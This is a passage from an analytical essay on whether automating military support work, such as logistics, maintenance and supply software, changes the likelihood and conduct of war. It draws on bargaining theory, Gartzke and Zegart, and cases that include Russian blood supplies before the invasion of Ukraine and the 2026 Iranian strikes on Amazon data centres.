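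AI may also give countries more to fight over. Lindsay's example is Taiwan, whose chip factories make the island more important to the United States. Fearon argues that war can also start because a country that is growing stronger can't reliably promise not to use its strength later. Its rival may prefer to fight now, as some German leaders did in 1914 because they feared Russia's growth. A lower cost of fighting makes that choice more tempting, and a rival's rapid automation could be the growth that prompts it.

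Lindsay's conclusion is a good reason to distrust confident claims that military AI will cause or prevent wars. But it covers everything from robot weapons to paperwork, and automating support alone has narrower effects. In this model, lower costs and strength that others can't see both raise the chance of war. Doing the adversary more harm reduces that chance, but this effect comes mostly from weapons, although better maintenance and faster target lists add to it. The model therefore suggests that support automation slightly raises the risk of war, by too little to detect in the record of actual wars.

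### Wars that settle less

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, makes firmer predictions than Lindsay. He expects that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive, and will encourage attacks on civilians.

Gartzke's reasoning depends on resolve, which is how much a side will sacrifice to get its way. Fighting usually ends when both sides have learned enough about each other's strength and resolve to agree on terms. A country that sends only machines risks little, so it shows little about how much it would sacrifice. Its opponent may even conclude that the country joined the war only because it risked so little, and that a few deaths would make it leave. Gartzke cites Somalia, where the loss of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw. A side that loses its machines can also build more and refuse to concede. In 1991, weeks of bombing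 did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait.

The same logic leads to attacks on civilians. If no enemy soldiers are within reach, a weaker side has little reason to destroy robots that the enemy will replace. Gartzke expects the weaker side to attack leaders, logistics, allies and eventually the population. The stronger side may do the same if destroying machines doesn't produce a surrender. Before the Second World War, Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. They planned to hit military targets precisely, found they couldn't, and ended up bombing cities.

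These historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The study of drone strikes in Pakistan found more attacks on civilians in cities, which fits the theory, but Gartzke co-wrote it. The three rounds of American attacks on Iran, in June 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, look like the frequent and indecisive wars he describes. But the United States fought them with aircraft, ships and missiles more than with robots, so they are evidence about wars with few casualties in general. Gartzke also doesn't expect more fighting everywhere, because he thinks weaker countries will concede peacefully where the outcome is obvious.

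Automating support should have a much weaker effect on signs of resolve, because soldiers still do the fighting. An adversary that sees an infantry brigade arrive learns the same thing about the resolve of the government that sent it, whether robots or truck drivers bring the brigade's food.

The theory fits support work best in the case of occupation. Controlling a hostile population takes many people, and Gartzke thinks this need for labour helped end European colonialism. He argues that cheap ground robots on patrol could make occupation attractive again. His argument concerns patrols, but machines could also take over the support work that a long occupation needs. The occupied population would then have fewer foreigners to attack and might attack local officials instead.

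### Whether a cheap threat is believable

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that signals need not be costly to be credible. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), Zegart writes that they were "deployed to die", because their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. She argues that such signals show a willingness to start fighting, but not to continue. The adversary knows that a democratic public is likely to lose patience with a war that kills many of its soldiers. A threat to send drones every day, at no risk to the sender, is easier to believe because the sender can keep carrying it out.

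Zegart tested part of this in *Cheap fights, credible threats* with a survey of 259 foreign military officers, and found that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed. The officers were attending American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford's account of the research. Foreign officers are a sensible group to ask because American threats are aimed at governments like theirs, but their opinions in a classroom may differ from their decisions under attack. Zegart also limits her claim to countries with armed drones facing countries without them, and to future drones that could survive in defended airspace.

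Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto disagree with her about drones used against terrorists. In their 2021 article, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they accept that drones do serious harm to the target, but find them weak at communicating a clear threat, making it credible, and assuring the target that the strikes will stop if it complies. Militants who expect the strikes to continue whatever they do have no reason to give in.

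Zegart and Gartzke may both be right, but about different demands. If a state would lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat, the target should believe it, and may give way over something minor. If the target would endure months of bombing rather than give in, it needs to know whether the other side would eventually send people, and attacks made with so little to lose don't show that. Gartzke similarly says that the loser of a contest between robots will concede only if the issue isn't critical.

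Zegart's argument about endurance applies to support work at least as well as to drones, because supply and repair determine how long a force can keep operating. An army that could maintain a distant campaign with few people abroad could more credibly threaten to stay. In 2026, however, Iran had other reasons to doubt that the United States would continue, and better supply software would have done little about them. American interceptors were running low, and Iranian leaders seemed to be waiting for the midterm elections.

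### Blood supplies and other signs of preparation

Movement of an army's support forces is a sign to an adversary that an attack may be coming. On 28 January 2022, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, three American officials said that Russia had also moved blood and other medical supplies there. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) reported that officials regarded such concrete signs as critical for judging whether Moscow was ready to invade. Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance (2022), in *US officials*, described the blood as part of a wider accumulation of medical supplies, troops and equipment. DFRLab, whose researchers work from public sources, covered the movement of blood and food in its *Russian War Report* (2022). Russia invaded on 24 February.

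Moving blood to a border is a telling sign because donated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to send large amounts there unless it expects casualties soon. But it is also fairly cheap, and a government that was bluffing could do it to look serious. Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* records that Ukraine's defence ministry called the report of these supplies unconfirmed and possibly part of Russia's psychological warfare. The supplies also showed only that Russia was ready to fight, not whether Vladimir Putin wanted a war or concessions.

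Smaller support forces would hide some of these signs. How many depends on what the attacker still has to move:

| Sign of preparation | Would automating support hide it? |
|---|---|
| Planning and supply staff moving forward | Mostly, if software lets them work from home |
| Reservists leaving civilian jobs | Mostly, where reserve units do support work |
| Blood and field hospitals | Only if fewer people will be in danger |
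| Fuel, ammunition and spare parts | Hardly, although better forecasts might reduce the amount |
| Tanks, ships and aircraft | No |

An attack on the scale of Russia's invasion of Ukraine would still be obvious, because automation doesn't reduce the fuel an army has to move or hide the trains that carry its tanks. Observers can also use software to search satellite images for fuel depots and field hospitals much faster than analysts can. Air campaigns are different because aircraft and ships may already be in the region, so the visible preparations consist largely of people and supplies arriving at bases, such as the logistics staff who moved to Port Shuaiba before the Iran war.

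Hiding signs of a military build-up would make peace harder to keep in two ways. An adversary with less warning has less time to make an offer that might avert war. And if a country has shown that it can attack without a visible build-up, its adversaries can no longer assume they are safe when they don't see one, so a nervous government may keep its forces on alert or strike first.

A leader who wants concessions needs the adversary to notice the preparations. Automating support doesn't prevent this, because the leader can still send troops where the adversary will see them, and faster logistics can get them there sooner. The quick American deployment to Kuwait in 1994 worked this way, and Iraq pulled its divisions back. Automation is worrying when a leader has already chosen war, because it allows preparations with fewer people in view.

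### Attacks on data centres and transport hubs

An adversary can also attack the machines and networks that made the war cheaper. On 1 March 2026, the day of the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, but an Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the site to learn what part it played in American military and intelligence work. These seem to be the first deliberate air attacks on commercial data centres in a war.

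Such attacks have a plausible military reason, because Amazon's cloud hosts the Maven Smart System and, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the American military also uses that cloud to run Claude for some intelligence work. But the Gulf sites may have held no American military data. According to researchers cited in a Georgia Tech article, cloud companies must generally keep such data in the United States or on its military bases, and the researchers knew of no exemption for the Gulf. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work.

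Banking, payment and delivery apps failed for civilians across the region, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from Gulf states that host American companies. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline.

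The strikes fit Gartzke's prediction that a weaker side will turn to logistics, allies and civilians. They are not strong evidence that automation was the reason, because Iran was attacking staffed bases at the same time and had an economic motive for hitting the data centres. Military use of commercial computing did give Iran a justification. RUSI explains that a data centre serving both banks and armies can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, but an attacker usually can't tell what is running inside.

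China's armed forces are adding AI to their logistics to supply operations faster and over longer distances, but this may also give an adversary better targets. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026), an Australian analysis, argues that the system needs constant data from sensors, planners and scattered units, and relies heavily on civilian companies and software. An enemy that got into the software could corrupt schedules and delay supplies for many units at once. Jamming could stop cargo drones and driverless vehicles without damaging them.

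Commanders would then lose track of what they had and where it was. They could go back to planning by hand, but the stocks might be in the wrong places, and China's many layers of approval would slow any change. The prediction models are also trained on peacetime data, a weakness that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect in any army. All this is still a forecast, since China has not fought a war since 1979 and most of its large exercises assume working communications. Spreading the load over civilian networks may also make the system harder to paralyse than the analysis suggests.

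Chinese military writers know about these dangers, which is one reason, according to The Strategist, that Beijing prefers short, decisive campaigns. Fear of American intervention is probably the larger reason. A government that doubts it can supply a long war may decide not to fight, but if it does fight, it has reason to strike as hard as it can at the start, before anyone disrupts its logistics networks. Its opponents likewise have reason to attack those networks early, and because these include ports, railways and data hubs that civilians also use, a limited clash could widen quickly.

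Protecting the networks would use up some of the savings from automation. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official quoted by Kahn, said that building more data centres in the Middle East might mean giving them missile defences. These defences need crews and scarce interceptors. According to The Strategist, Chinese commanders are likely to face the same choice between guarding civilian hubs and everything else.

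In the model, an adversary's counter-attack raises A's cost of war, cA, back to its level before automation. If A expects this, its demand and the chance of war also return to their earlier levels. If A accounts for the savings from automation but not the counter-attack, it demands 0.725 instead of 0.70 and runs a 31.25 percent risk of a war that will cost it as much as before.
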